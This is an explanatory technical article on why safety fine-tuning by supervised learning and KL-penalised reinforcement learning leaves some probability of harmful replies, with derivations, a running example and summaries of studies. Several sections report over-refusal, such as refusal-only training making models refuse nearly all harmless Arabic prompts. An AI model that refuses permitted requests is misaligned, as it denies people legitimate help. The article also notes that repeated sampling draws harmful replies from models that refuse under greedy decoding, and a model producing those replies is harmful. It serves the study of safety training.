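# Mode-seeking and mass-covering objectives in safety fine-tuning, and the harmful replies they leave possible

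## What do top reply, harmful probability and KL divergence mean?

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict how a text continues from a large body of text, and mostly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on example refusals to make those refusals more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring function rates them, and training makes replies with good scores more probable. A model trained with both methods will usually refuse a harmful request that a user tries once. It may still produce a harmful reply on the hundredth try, because a language model has a probability for every possible reply and each try is a new draw.

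How much probability a model leaves on harmful replies depends partly on its training objective. Researchers compare objectives using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions and changes when the two are swapped. SFT minimises it in one direction, called "mass-covering", while reinforcement learning usually includes it as a penalty in the opposite direction, called "mode-seeking". These names are misleading if taken literally, because they imply that reinforcement learning should concentrate a model's probability on refusals and remove it from all other replies, while SFT should leave some on harmful replies. Explaining why they mislead requires some definitions.

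### Replies as draws from a distribution

A language model builds a reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes one score per token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores z into probabilities: token v gets exp(z_v) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, including that of the token that ends the text:

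P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(end | everything before)

The product is needed because there are too many possible texts to list a probability for each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, as Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every finite text, including harmful ones, has some probability under the model, however small.

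A decoding rule selects a reply from the model's distribution. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so each whole reply occurs with the probability the model assigns it. Deployed systems often change these probabilities. They may divide the scores by a temperature before the softmax, where values below 1 favour the most likely tokens and values above 1 make the probabilities more equal. Truncation discards the least likely tokens at each step, which can make some replies impossible.

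The *top reply* is the one produced by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and involves no chance. It can differ from the single most likely whole reply, which statisticians call the mode of the distribution. The most probable token at one step may lead to a thousand different continuations that each have a small probability, while a less probable token leads almost always to the same text, which can make that text the more likely reply overall.

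The mode can be very improbable. If every token of a reply has probability 0.45, the first ten tokens together have probability 0.45¹⁰, about one in 2,900. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) called the mode of translation models "essentially arbitrary" because they found that the most likely outputs have so little probability.

### Harmful probability

For one prompt, the *harmful probability* is the total probability of all the replies that a judge would class as harmful:

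H(prompt) = sum of P(reply | prompt) over all harmful replies

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call the same quantity "query-risk". Their judge is a language model that scores replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A stricter or looser judge, or a different temperature, would give a different H for the same model. The plain definition assumes temperature 1 and no truncation.

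The chance of at least one harmful reply in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − H)ᵏ, where H is the harmful probability. With H = 0.001, a thousand samples contain at least one harmful reply with probability 0.63. Angell and colleagues note that a deployed service with a harmful probability of one in a million and a million queries a day would produce one harmful reply a day on average. The *harmful tail* is the set of harmful replies that remain possible but are individually rare, and may be rare even in total. A greedy test cannot measure this tail because it examines only one reply per prompt. In all five models that Angell and colleagues tested, repeated sampling produced harmful replies to many requests that the models refused under greedy decoding.

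### A running example

Take one harmful request and an invented pretrained model with the following distribution over replies.

| Kind of reply | Number of texts | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal template | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Other refusals | several | below 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmful replies | 900 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

The most likely single text is the refusal template, which has probability 0.05, while each harmful text has probability 0.001. But the harmful probability, the total over all harmful texts, is 0.90, so about nine in ten samples will be harmful.

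The top reply can be a refusal or a harmful text, depending on how the replies begin. Suppose that all the refusals open with "I", which gives that token a probability of 0.10. If 600 of the harmful replies open with "Sure", that token has a probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding picks it and the top reply is harmful. If the harmful replies instead open with thirty different words, with thirty replies for each word, no harmful opening has a probability above 0.03, so greedy decoding picks "I" and the top reply is a refusal. In both cases, the harmful probability is 0.90 and the template is fifty times as probable as any one harmful text.

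The table is lopsided because there are few ways to word a refusal and many ways to comply, so a small total probability concentrated on one wording can outrank a large total spread over hundreds. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, consider a sentence with 20 equally good translations, where the training data sometimes swaps in one of 10 bad outputs. A perfectly trained model's mode, its single most probable output, is still a good translation as long as the swaps affect less than a third of the examples. If the task instead has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good answers, as they imagine for the abstract of a scientific paper, a contamination rate of about 8 in 10³⁰ is enough to make a bad output the mode. The effect also appears in real models. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the exact mode of LLaMA-7B on 1,000 instructions, it was an empty text for 70.7 percent of them.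 The figure was 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

In the running example, the low-variety text happens to be the safe one. Real refusals also look this uniform, at least at the start. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with "I'm sorry, but I". This makes the template plausible, but it doesn't show that the template's probability is 0.05 or any other value, because the model had already been fine-tuned and a shared opening doesn't mean the full replies match.

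### KL divergence in both directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × ln[P(outcome) / Q(outcome)]

The KL divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because the average is over draws from the first distribution. When one distribution is a fixed target and the other is a model in training, *forward KL* is KL(target ‖ model) and *reverse KL* is KL(model ‖ target).

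A calculation with two outcomes, "refusal" and "harmful", shows how far apart the directions can lie. Let the target be the pretrained model of the running example, with 0.10 on refusals and 0.90 on harmful replies, and let the model in training have 0.99 and 0.01. (Treating all 900 harmful texts as one outcome changes nothing here, provided that training keeps the proportions within each group as they were.) Then

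forward KL = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.99) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.01) = −0.23 + 4.05 = 3.82

reverse KL = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90) = 2.270 − 0.045 ≈ 2.22

As the model's harmful probability falls further, the two values part company:

| Model's harmful probability | Forward KL(target ‖ model) | Reverse KL(model ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 0.0001 | 7.96 | 2.30 |
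| 0 | infinite | 2.30 |

Forward KL gives the harmful outcome a fixed weight of 0.90, so it grows without limit as the model's probability of that outcome approaches zero. Reverse KL weights each outcome by the model's own probability, so an outcome the model no longer produces adds nothing to the sum. If the model always refuses, only the refusal term remains, and reverse KL equals ln(1/0.10) = 2.30.

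If the target contains only refusals, the reverse KL, rather than the forward KL, can be infinite. A model with harmful probability 0.01 has a forward KL of ln(1/0.99), about 0.01, because the harmful outcome has zero weight in the average. Its reverse KL is infinite because the model sometimes produces a reply that has zero probability under the target.

### The two kinds of training

SFT on refusals trains the model on pairs of a harmful request and a refusal, minimising the average of −ln P(refusal | request) over the pairs. In the running example, if the training reply is the refusal template, the loss starts at −ln 0.05, about 3.0, and reaches zero only when the template has all the probability. Minimising this loss is ordinary maximum likelihood, and it also minimises the forward KL divergence from the training data to the model. This is because the divergence equals the loss minus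 the entropy of the data, a measure of the data's variety that does not depend on the model. The target is therefore the collection of example refusals, which contains no harmful replies.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs no example replies. The model generates a reply, a reward function R scores it, and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable; because the replies come from the model as it currently is, the sampling is *on-policy*. Reward alone would let the model drift into any odd text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, the *anchor*. The anchor may be the pretrained model or, more often, the model as it stood after SFT. Training then maximises

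J = E[R] − β·KL(model ‖ anchor)

where E[R] is the average reward of the model's own replies and β, the penalty strength, sets how many units of reward one unit of divergence costs. The divergence runs from the model to the anchor, so it is a reverse KL with the anchor in the place of the target; Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe this as the typical choice. Suppose in the running example that a refusal earns 1 and a harmful reply 0, and that the anchor is the pretrained model. Before any training J is 0.10, all of it reward. A model that always refuses, with its refusals in the old proportions, earns 1 and pays 2.30β. Under this penalty even the complete removal of harmful replies has a finite price.

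### One Gaussian and two peaks

The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" for the two directions of KL divergence come from a textbook example. The target distribution has two equal peaks, at −3 and +3, each with standard deviation 1. The model is a single Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only one peak. The Gaussian can either widen to cover both peaks, which puts its highest point between them, where the target has little probability, or fit one peak and ignore the other.

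| Single Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: centre 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| On one peak: centre 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Forward KL is much lower for the broad curve than for the narrow one. Half of the draws from the target land on the far peak, where the narrow curve has almost no probability, and each such draw adds a large amount to its divergence. Forward KL is called *mass-covering*, or "zero-avoiding", because minimising it pushes the model to avoid near-zero probability wherever the target has some. *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "mean-seeking" instead, and describes the drawback of this coverage as an overestimate of the target's long tail.

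Reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve. All its draws land where the target has plenty of probability, and missing half of the target adds at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the divergence. The broad curve does worse because it often draws from the valley. Reverse KL is therefore called *mode-seeking*, a mode being a peak. It is also called "zero-forcing", since the model must have zero probability wherever the target has zero. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains that the model can neglect the other peak because an outcome with no probability under the model adds nothing to the sum. Chance can determine which peak the model settles on. In an experiment in *Latent State Marginalization as a Low-cost Approach for Improving Exploration* (2022), a Gaussian trained against a target with four peaks captured one of them, and which one depended on the random starting point.

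This difference between forward and reverse KL depends on the model being too limited to match its target. A curve with two peaks could match it, bringing both divergences to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, an outcome's probability under the model differs from its probability under the target by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. *TMPO* presents this as a guarantee specific to forward KL, but the inequality holds in either direction, so a reverse KL close to zero rules out a missing peak just as firmly. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) says that highly expressive models may weaken both tendencies, but expects some difference to remain in practice. Agarwal and colleagues found a difference when they trained small language models to imitate a larger one. The outputs became less varied as they moved from forward towards reverse KL.

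The word "mode" is harder to apply to replies than to curves. A curve has peaks because its outcomes lie along a line, but texts have no such natural order, so the nearest thing to a peak is a family of similar replies, such as all the refusals. In this sense, the largest mode in the running example is the harmful family, with a total probability of 0.90, although the single most likely text is a refusal. The term "mode-seeking" does not specify whether a model would seek the most likely family or the most likely text.

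The labels are nonetheless now used in writing on language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes SFT as mode covering and reinforcement learning as mode seeking. It explains that SFT pulls probability away from old behaviour to cover the new data, while reinforcement learning can shift part of the distribution and leave the rest alone. By this account, SFT preserves less of what a model already knows than reinforcement learning does, although its broad coverage might suggest the opposite.

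### Two meanings of "forward KL"

The term "forward KL" can refer to the SFT loss or to a penalty in reinforcement learning, and the two are easy to confuse. In SFT, it is the divergence from the training data to the model. In reinforcement learning, it is the penalty KL(anchor ‖ model), which a developer can use in place of KL(model ‖ anchor). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two penalties on mathematical reasoning and calls KL(anchor ‖ model) mode-covering, because it penalises a model for assigning too little probability to what the anchor supports.

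As harmful replies become less likely, one of the two "forward KLs" shrinks and the other grows. In the running example, with all refusals counted as one outcome, the divergence from refusal data to the model is about 0.01 at a harmful probability of 0.01 and about 0.0001 at 0.0001. The divergence from the pretrained anchor to the model rises from 3.82 to 7.96 over the same range, and it grows without limit as the harmful probability approaches zero.

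Adding a forward-KL penalty to reinforcement learning does not turn it into forward-KL training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient of a reward objective with this penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL, and that the objective's target distribution may not be mass-covering. That distribution depends on the reward, the anchor and the penalty strength, as well as the direction of the KL term.

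## What does supervised fine-tuning on refusals do to harmful replies?

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals lowers the probability of harmful replies even though the training data contain none. Harmful replies lose probability only because refusals gain it and the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one. If every example is a refusal, an ideally trained model would give harmful replies zero probability, but real training usually leaves them some.

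### The loss as a forward KL divergence

For one prompt, the SFT loss equals the forward KL divergence KL(D ‖ P) plus the entropy of D, where D is the distribution of replies in the training data and P is the model's distribution. D and its entropy stay fixed during training. *TMS* (2026) notes that D may come from human experts, verifiers or a teacher model.

Aboulalaâ writes this divergence as a sum over tokens. Each term compares the next-token probabilities of the data and the model after an opening that occurs in the data. Refusals do not open with "Sure, here is", so no term covers what the model writes after those words.

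Now let ε be the model's harmful probability for the prompt, and suppose that all its other replies are refusals. Each refusal then has probability (1 − ε) times its share among the refusals, and the divergence splits in two:

KL(D ‖ P) = −ln(1 − ε) + KL(D ‖ the model's refusals)

The first term is the entire penalty for harmful replies, and the second compares the wording of the refusals in the data with the wording of the model's refusals. The first term is 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when the probability of a harmful reply is 90 percent, as in the running example, about 0.01 nats at 1 percent, and 0.0001 nats at 0.01 percent. Small differences in wording can add more to the loss than a low probability of harmful replies does. If the data use two refusals equally often and the model uses them in a ratio of 60 to 40, the second term is 0.02 nats, twice the penalty for a harmful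 probability of 1 percent. A developer who watches only the loss would therefore struggle to distinguish a model that replies harmfully once in a hundred tries from one that does so once in ten thousand.

Because of the softmax, fine-tuning on refusals lowers the probability of harmful replies that are not in the training data. At each position, a gradient step raises the score of the token in the training example and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The step lowers the score of "Sure" substantially if it has probability 0.60 as a first token, but hardly at all if it has probability 0.001. The same rule applies to harmful openings and to harmless ones that are not in the training example.

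### What does "mass-covering" cover?

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes SFT as forward KL and gives it the usual label, mass-covering. The target is the set of fine-tuning examples, so covering it means giving probability to every reply in them. The objective doesn't require the model to keep probability on every reply the pretrained model could produce, harmful ones included, because the pretrained model is only the starting point. If the examples are all refusals, the optimum matches them and gives harmful replies zero probability. A softmax model can approach this optimum but never reach it.

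Forward KL can move a model further from its starting point than reverse KL does. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a teacher's output probabilities. On questions about news that the model did not know beforehand, it reached 38 percent accuracy with forward KL and 11 percent with reverse KL. On a tool-use task that it could already partly do, it reached 66 and 56 percent. The experiment reused the settings of the main experiments, which trained with forward KL, so tuning may explain part of the gap. The result still fits the definitions, because forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs and so pulls the student towards answers that it would almost never produce itself. In the same way, SFT can teach refusals to a pretrained model that rarely refuses.

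Coverage becomes a problem when the examples include harmful replies. Suppose that a fraction c of the examples comply harmfully. Leaving wording aside, the loss is

−(1 − c) × ln(1 − ε) − c × ln ε

The loss is lowest when ε, the model's probability of replying harmfully, equals c, the fraction of training examples that comply harmfully. If 0.5 percent of the examples comply harmfully, the optimal harmful probability is 0.5 percent, and further training moves the model towards that figure from either side. A model with a harmful probability of 0.01 percent would have a loss about 0.015 nats above the optimum, and a model that never complied would have an infinite loss. The optimum is therefore a *contamination floor* that more training on the same data does not remove.

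The calculation assumes that the model cannot distinguish contaminated examples from clean ones. A large model trained on the data for several epochs could memorise which prompts have harmful replies. It would then comply on those prompts and refuse on the rest, and its probability of giving a harmful reply to a new prompt would depend on which group the prompt resembles.

There is no direct evidence for a floor as low as 0.5 percent, and the nearest experiment is too small to detect one. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) mixed harmful medical advice into harmless fine-tuning data at rates from 1 to 20 percent, mainly using a model with half a billion parameters. He found no harmful signal in the model's outputs below 7.5 percent contamination, even with a method that amplifies the differences between the fine-tuned model and the original. But the test had only 30 prompts, and a model that replied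 harmfully 1 percent of the time would produce no harmful replies in about 74 percent of such tests, assuming independent replies. Amplification also changes the distribution of replies, so the harm rates of 13 to 27 percent that Parekh reports at higher contamination are not the model's own probabilities of replying harmfully.

The same floor on the rate of harmful replies applies to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's replies. If the teacher gives a harmful reply once in a thousand samples, a set of 20,000 sampled replies will contain about twenty harmful ones unless the developer filters them out. If the student instead minimises the forward KL from the teacher's full distribution, at the optimum it also gives harmful replies at the teacher's rate of 0.1 percent.

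### Why do the last harmful replies take the longest to remove?

Even with perfectly clean data, a model needs time to approach the optimum. The simplest model with this behaviour has one adjustable number, s, the score of refusing minus the score of complying. Its harmful probability is

ε = 1 / (1 + eˢ)

The loss is −ln(1 − ε), and its slope with respect to s is −ε. Under gradient descent with very small steps, s therefore rises at the rate ε. When s rises by a small amount, ε falls by ε(1 − ε) times that amount. Multiplying the two rates gives

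dε/dt = −ε²(1 − ε)

where t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. One factor of ε appears because the gradient shrinks as the loss approaches zero. The other appears because the softmax turns a fixed change in score into an ever smaller change in probability.

When ε is small, 1 − ε is close to one and 1/ε is approximately t plus a constant, so the harmful probability falls as 1/t. Cutting it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes about ten times as much training as cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent. The derivation leaves out almost everything about a language model, but the 1/t rate is not limited to models with one parameter. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that, with a fixed learning rate, the loss falls as 1/t for linear classifiers with any number of parameters, provided that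 some setting of the parameters classifies every example correctly. When the loss and the harmful probability are small, they are almost equal, so they fall at the same rate.

### Optimisers, shared parameters and finite data

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. The common optimiser Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so its steps stay about as large when the gradient shrinks. With Adam, s in the one-parameter model rises at a steady rate, so ε falls exponentially. Each tenfold cut in ε requires s to rise by ln 10, about 2.3, whatever the value of ε. The table compares plain gradient descent with Adam, assuming that Adam raises s by one unit per unit of time.

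| Harmful probability reached | Time from 0.90, plain gradient descent | Time from 0.90, steady steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 106 | 6.8 |
| 0.001 | 1,008 | 9.1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 11.4 |

Zhang, Zou and Cao proved a result of this kind for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024). Under Adam, the loss eventually falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. Their proof leaves out the small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that Adam adds to prevent division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári analyse what happens with the constant included in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026). While the gradient is large compared with the constant, Adam's steps depend mainly on the gradient's sign. Once the gradient is small, the steps become proportional to it, as in plain gradient descent. In the one-parameter model,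 this switch happens when the probability of a harmful reply is about one in a hundred million. A large model spreads the gradient over billions of parameters, so the switch could happen much earlier.

Plain gradient descent can also converge faster than 1/t. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves near-exponential convergence for suitably chosen step sizes. The slow rate therefore comes from combining the loss with a fixed learning rate, not from forward KL alone. In practice, developers usually reduce the learning rate towards zero over a limited number of steps, so the sum of the learning rates is finite. In the one-parameter model, some harmful probability then remains under either optimiser.

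Training can be slow because a language model uses the same weights for all prompts and so cannot adjust a separate s for each one. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer softmax network to imitate a fixed network whose outputs concentrated on a few options. The average loss fell as t^(−1/3), where t is training time, so a tenfold reduction took about a thousand times as much training. This happened with both Adam and plain gradient descent. The slow rate comes from averaging over inputs. Larger weights make most predictions sharper, but on some inputs two options nearly tie, and those inputs keep the average loss up. Liu and colleagues also found the same exponent in the pretraining of the Pythia language models. Safety training could have a similar difficulty with requests on the border between harmful and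 harmless, although their experiments did not include refusals.

With finite data, the target is the training set, which may contain a smaller share of harmful replies than its source produces. A source that complies harmfully 0.3 percent of the time produces a thousand refusals in a row about one time in twenty. The optimum of SFT on those refusals gives harmful replies zero probability, because the sample contains none. The more serious limit of finite data is that the loss covers only the prompts in the training set.

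### What happens on other prompts?

Training on one prompt also changes the model's replies to other prompts, because they all depend on the same parameters. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this effect with a similarity measure based on gradients, the directions in which training on each prompt would change the parameters. To a first approximation, a training step on a harmful prompt changes the probability of refusing another prompt in proportion to this similarity. If the similarity is close to zero, the model largely keeps its earlier behaviour on the second prompt. When a harmful request takes an unfamiliar form, the model could therefore keep most of the probability that the pretrained model gave to harmful replies.

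Refusals also spread to harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked harmful rose above 20 percent. The researchers also tracked the total probability that the smallest model assigned to a set of refusals when asked how hurricanes form. This probability reached about 10 percent in the early and middle stages of training, although the model's replies to ordinary prompts remained good overall.

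In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) directly varied how similar the test prompts were to the training prompts. They rewrote harmful training prompts, such as a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, as harmless ones, such as a request to open the cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4 percent of the rewritten prompts before SFT and all of them after SFT on refusals alone. It refused 71 percent after SFT in which harmless examples made up 80 percent of the loss. When further rewording removed more details of the original requests, the rates fell to 96 percent with refusals alone and 45 percent with the mixed data. Refusal therefore weakens as prompts become less similar to the training prompts, and it weakens more when the data also include ordinary replies. The experiment measured this on harmless prompts, but the same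 mechanism should also make the model less likely to refuse harmful prompts that differ greatly from the training prompts.

### Refusal-only training in Arabic

If a model trains only on harmful requests and refusals, nothing in the loss prevents it from refusing everything. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured how quickly this happens. They started with five existing models, four of them already tuned to follow instructions. They took harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset, translated into Modern Standard Arabic, and paired them with refusals. Training ran for up to 100 steps, with 32 examples per step and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

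The researchers tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful human-written Arabic prompts that were not in the training data. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, classified each reply as a refusal or not. It was correct on 88.7 percent of the 300 replies that human annotators checked. Each table cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

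| Model | Before training | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.3 / 86.0 | 30.0 / 92.3 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Fanar 9B | 29.2 / 74.6 | 46.3 / 87.5 | 96.0 / 99.9 | 96.8 / 100.0 | 96.8 / 100.0 | 97.1 / 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4 / 79.9 | 26.5 / 92.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
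| Qwen 3B | 9.5 / 71.0 | 9.5 / 72.3 | 15.7 / 85.2 | 37.8 / 95.7 | 82.8 / 100.0 | 93.7 / 100.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.2 / 70.0 | 9.4 / 74.2 | 18.4 / 92.0 | 65.6 / 99.7 | 85.4 / 99.8 | 94.9 / 100.0 |

Three models refused at least 96 percent of harmless prompts after ten training steps, or 320 examples. The two Qwen models took 30 steps to pass 80 percent. Making refusal more likely on every prompt lowers the loss on all the training examples at once, so the model can fit them without learning which requests are harmful. The speed also shows that shared parameters can help SFT when all the examples push those parameters in the same direction.

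A model can refuse every test prompt and still have some probability of giving a harmful reply. With one reply per prompt, a model whose average probability of a harmful reply was 0.24 percent would still refuse all 1,254 prompts about one time in twenty. A reply can also fail to count as a refusal without being harmful. In the human check, 44 replies to harmful prompts were not effective refusals. The annotators classed 25 as harmful and the rest as mixed refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

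### Mixing in ordinary examples

The usual remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful replies, so that refusing everything raises the loss. Zbib and colleagues tried mixtures with 5 to 30 percent refusals. Among each model's training runs that refused at least 90 percent of harmful prompts, they selected the one that refused the fewest harmless prompts. The last column of the table gives results for harmful prompts in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), which the training data did not include.

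| Model | Refusals in the mixture | Harmless prompts refused, before → after | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmful Arabizi prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 5% | 19.4 → 16.5 | 86.2 → 92.3 | 70.0 → 74.8 |
| Fanar 9B | 20% | 28.8 → 14.0 | 74.7 → 90.0 | 43.8 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 10.6 → 22.0 | 79.6 → 92.8 | 83.8 → 88.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 5% | 9.5 → 22.6 | 71.1 → 92.8 | 22.9 → 34.8 |
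| Qwen 7B | 5% | 8.3 → 18.6 | 69.9 → 92.4 | 30.0 → 43.3 |

Mixed data prevented the collapse, but none of the selected models refused every harmful prompt. The selection used the same test prompts as the results, so the results may look somewhat better than they should. In repeat runs with different random seeds, four of the models stayed above 90 percent every time, while Fanar did so in two of three runs.

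One explanation for the missing refusals is that the model cannot tell some harmful requests from harmless ones. If it could, the forward-KL optimum would give harmful replies no probability, even on mixed data. For prompts the model cannot tell apart, the optimum is to reproduce the average of their replies, as with contaminated data. If 20 percent of the prompts in such a group have helpful replies, the model would comply 20 percent of the time, even on the harmful prompts. This fits Fanar's results, where refusal of harmful prompts fell from 88 to 79 percent as the share of refusals in the data fell from 25 to 5 percent. The researchers caution that they did not equalise the amount of training across mixtures, so the ratio may not be the only cause.

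The choice of ordinary examples matters as well as their number. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful training prompts. After safety training with the general instructions, the uncensored Llama 3 refused 96 percent of school mathematics problems, but only 1 percent after training with the matched prompts. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the matched prompts lowered the refusal rate from almost 100 to 59 percent, still above the 17 percent measured before any safety training. However, they also raised the share of replies without refusal phrases on one benchmark of harmful requests, from 1.4 percent with the general instructions to 8 percent.

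The Arabizi results show that the effect of SFT depends heavily on the form of the prompt. SFT raised refusal of harmful Arabizi prompts in every model, but no model refused as many as 90 percent of them, and three refused fewer than 55 percent. These figures are less certain than those for standard Arabic, because Qwen3Guard was correct on only 77.5 percent of the Arabizi replies that annotators checked. Zbib and colleagues suggest that training only on standard Arabic contributed to the weak transfer, but they did not test this by training a model on Arabizi refusals.

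## Why can a KL penalty leave harmful replies possible when the top reply is a refusal?

Unlike SFT on refusals, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a target that includes harmful replies. The policy that maximizes its objective is a reweighted copy of the anchor, so it can still produce every reply the anchor could. Its top reply can be a refusal even if one sample in ten, or one in a million, is harmful. A short formula gives the exact share of harmful replies.

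### Deriving the optimum

For one prompt, let π(y) be the model's probability of reply y, and π_anchor(y) the anchor's. The expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the model's own replies, so they fit into one sum:

J = sum over y of π(y) × [R(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_anchor(y))]

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, find the distribution that maximises J by rearranging this sum. Taking −β outside the brackets leaves ln(π(y)/π_anchor(y)) − R(y)/β inside them. Since R(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(R(y)/β), the two terms combine into one logarithm:

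J = −β × sum over y of π(y) × ln[π(y) / (π_anchor(y) × exp(R(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, but the values of π_anchor(y) × exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to one, so they do not form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, Z, solves the problem:

π*(y) = π_anchor(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Written in terms of π*, the objective becomes

J = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the anchor, the rewards and β, but not on the model being trained. Training can therefore raise J only by reducing the model's divergence from π*, so π* is the only optimum. The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution.

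For any finite reward, exp(R(y)/β) is greater than zero, so a reply has zero probability under π* only if it has zero probability under the anchor. The anchor's softmax gives every reply a probability above zero, so every reply also has a probability above zero under π*.

In the running example, refusals have an anchor probability of 0.10 and a reward of 1, while harmful replies have an anchor probability of 0.90 and a reward of 0. With β = 0.2, refusals get a weight of 0.10 × e⁵, or 14.84, and harmful replies keep their weight of 0.90. Z is 15.74, so π* gives refusals 94.3 percent and harmful replies 5.7 percent. This distribution has J = 0.551. A model that always refuses gets the highest possible reward but has a lower J, 1 − 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.539.

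### Why does the optimum keep some harmful probability?

The complete removal of harmful replies has a finite price, 2.30β in this example, so it may seem odd that the optimum never pays it in full. The explanation is that each further portion of harmful probability costs more to remove than the one before. Let ε again be the model's harmful probability. Moving a small amount of probability from harmful replies to refusals raises the expected reward by Δ per unit moved, where Δ is the reward gap, here 1. The penalty rises by

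β × [ln 9 − ln(ε / (1 − ε))]

per unit moved, where 9 is the anchor's ratio of harmful replies to refusals. With β = 0.2, this price is 0.72 when the model's harmful probability is 20 percent, so further removal is worthwhile. At 5.7 percent the price is exactly 1, equal to the gain in reward. It reaches 1.36 at 1 percent and 3.20 at one in a million, and it grows without limit as the harmful probability approaches zero. No finite reward gap can pay for the last portion. The total price stays finite because the remaining portions shrink faster than their unit price rises.

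### The anchor as a prior

Multiplying old probabilities by a factor and rescaling them is also how Bayes' rule updates beliefs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum this way, with the anchor as the prior, exp(R(y)/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, cites Korbak and colleagues but also traces the result to earlier work on "control as inference", which treats choosing good actions as a problem of statistical inference.

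In the running example with β = 0.2, the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a harmful reply. The evidence favours refusals by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so the posterior odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of a refusal. Finite evidence can make a harmful reply very unlikely, but it cannot reduce a nonzero prior probability to zero.

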